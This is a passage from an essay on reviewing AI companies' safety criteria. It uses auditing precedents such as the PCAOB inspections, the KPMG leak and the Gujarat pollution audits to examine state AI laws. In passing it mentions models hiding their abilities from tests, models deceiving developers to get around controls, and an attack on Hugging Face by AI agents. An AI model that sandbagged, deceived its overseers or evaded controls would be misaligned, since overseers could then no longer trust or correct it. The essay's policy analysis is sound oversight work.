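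They also don't show that 39% of all audits are deficient, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones. Suppose 10% of audits are risky, and 60% of the risky audits and 15% of the rest are deficient. Then 19.5% of all audits are deficient, but if half of the inspected audits are risky, inspectors will find deficiencies in 37.5% of the audits they inspect. A change from one year to the next could also come from a different selection or stricter inspectors.

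The deficiency rate can also become a target. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges. Former staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Like Volkswagen, KPMG had changed its behavior for a test it knew about, revising some of its work before the inspectors arrived.

The PCAOB also writes the standards that auditors must follow, subject to the SEC's approval. When it started work in 2003, it adopted the profession's existing standards as "interim" ones, and many were still in force almost 20 years later. The board inspected audits every year but did not review its standards as regularly, though it had the expertise and authority to do so.

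### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave a more general warning in *The Audit Society* (1997). He studied the rapid spread of auditing in Britain to hospitals, universities and other public services. Much of the work these services do is hard to judge directly, so auditors check the systems that organizations use to check themselves. Organizations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. The audit then reassures people without necessarily telling them much about the quality of the work. Power called such audits rituals of verification. When an audit misses a disaster, people usually demand more auditing.

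Illinois' audits of AI companies could easily develop this way. The law requires a detailed assessment of each company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and power. An auditor can check that from job descriptions and meeting minutes. It is much harder to find out whether a test would detect a model hiding its abilities.

Power warns about what can happen, but he doesn't establish that audits are useless. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested the effect of PCAOB inspections by comparing auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries that didn't allow it. Among auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might go out of business and more reports of weak financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating earnings. The threat of inspection apparently made auditors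 more willing to deliver bad news. However, these auditors were applying existing standards, so the study supports inspecting their work but doesn't show that anyone would notice a bad standard.

### What can stop the regress

Adding another layer of reviewers can't end the regress, because someone would have to review their criteria too. The best check is a real outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the test. Banks can compare a risk model with the next day's losses, but AI companies can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether their safety tests work.

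People can learn from smaller incidents if they count the right ones. Illinois will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but three of the four types of incident the law covers require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It isn't clear whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have qualified. BP's injury rate had a similar gap, because it left out leaks that hurt nobody.

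Review by rivals can help when there is little data on outcomes. Elon Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese AI companies test each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults. They might also exaggerate the faults, steal ideas, or go easy on each other because each will be reviewed in turn. Deloitte's clean report on Andersen is a reason not to rely on rivals alone. University researchers or insurers would have different motives, but they would need access and enough staff.

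Publication lets people other than the appointed reviewers find mistakes. But companies have real secrets to protect, and auditing offers a useful compromise. When PCAOB inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism secret for 12 months, then publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to act on outside findings. It might also have reduced the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's study, which found no public response to most outside findings. However, a year may be too long for AI, and someone would still have to judge whether the fix was good enough.

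Legal liability has an unusual advantage because a court can reject a company's safety criteria as well as its conduct. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), the crews of two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugboat companies supplied radios, but an appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, on the grounds that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be negligent even if it had fully followed its own safety framework.

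But courts act after someone has suffered harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could cover at most a tenth. The new state laws add little to the pressure from lawsuits. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and neither it nor New York's law gives victims a new right to sue.

Real outcomes are the best final check on safety criteria when failures are common. No single check is good enough for rare disasters, but reviewers with different motives are more useful if they publish their evidence and a regulator can act on it.

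### Cost, delay, capture and scarce expertise

Good reviews are expensive, as the need for 400 unpublished software flaws shows. New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering their laws, which is fair because those developers make the work necessary. Regulators can also limit the expense by concentrating on the few criteria that determine whether a company releases a model or adds safeguards. Smaller companies are mostly exempt, since the heaviest duties in all three states apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

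Delay is a more serious objection, because a slow review could leave a bad rule in force or hold up a useful model. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than auditors' methods. One reply is to let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require 30 days' notice before it loosens one. The company might then put off tightening a rule that would be slow to loosen again, but a temporary rule with an expiry date would reduce that problem.

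Capture is likely when a company chooses and pays its reviewer, as Illinois allows. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved.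 It also didn't change the pollution limits. An auditor assigned to an AI company rather than hired by it would probably report more honestly on whether the company had met its threshold, but would still need instructions to examine the threshold itself.

A shortage of experts makes independent review harder. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, told Fathom that clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Fathom recommends accreditation and rules on independence. It also recommends clearer liability, because evaluators who could face unlimited claims may stay out of the field. Fathom describes a divide between professional auditors, who know how to collect evidence and stay independent, and technical researchers, who know how AI systems fail. Mixed teams could begin work before many people have both kinds of expertise.

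Experts also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. By the time Ziosi's report on California's law came out in November 2026, one of its authors had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Another author had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under the law. A regulator can't easily avoid hiring people with ties to the industry, but it could require them to disclose those ties and wait before reviewing a former employer.
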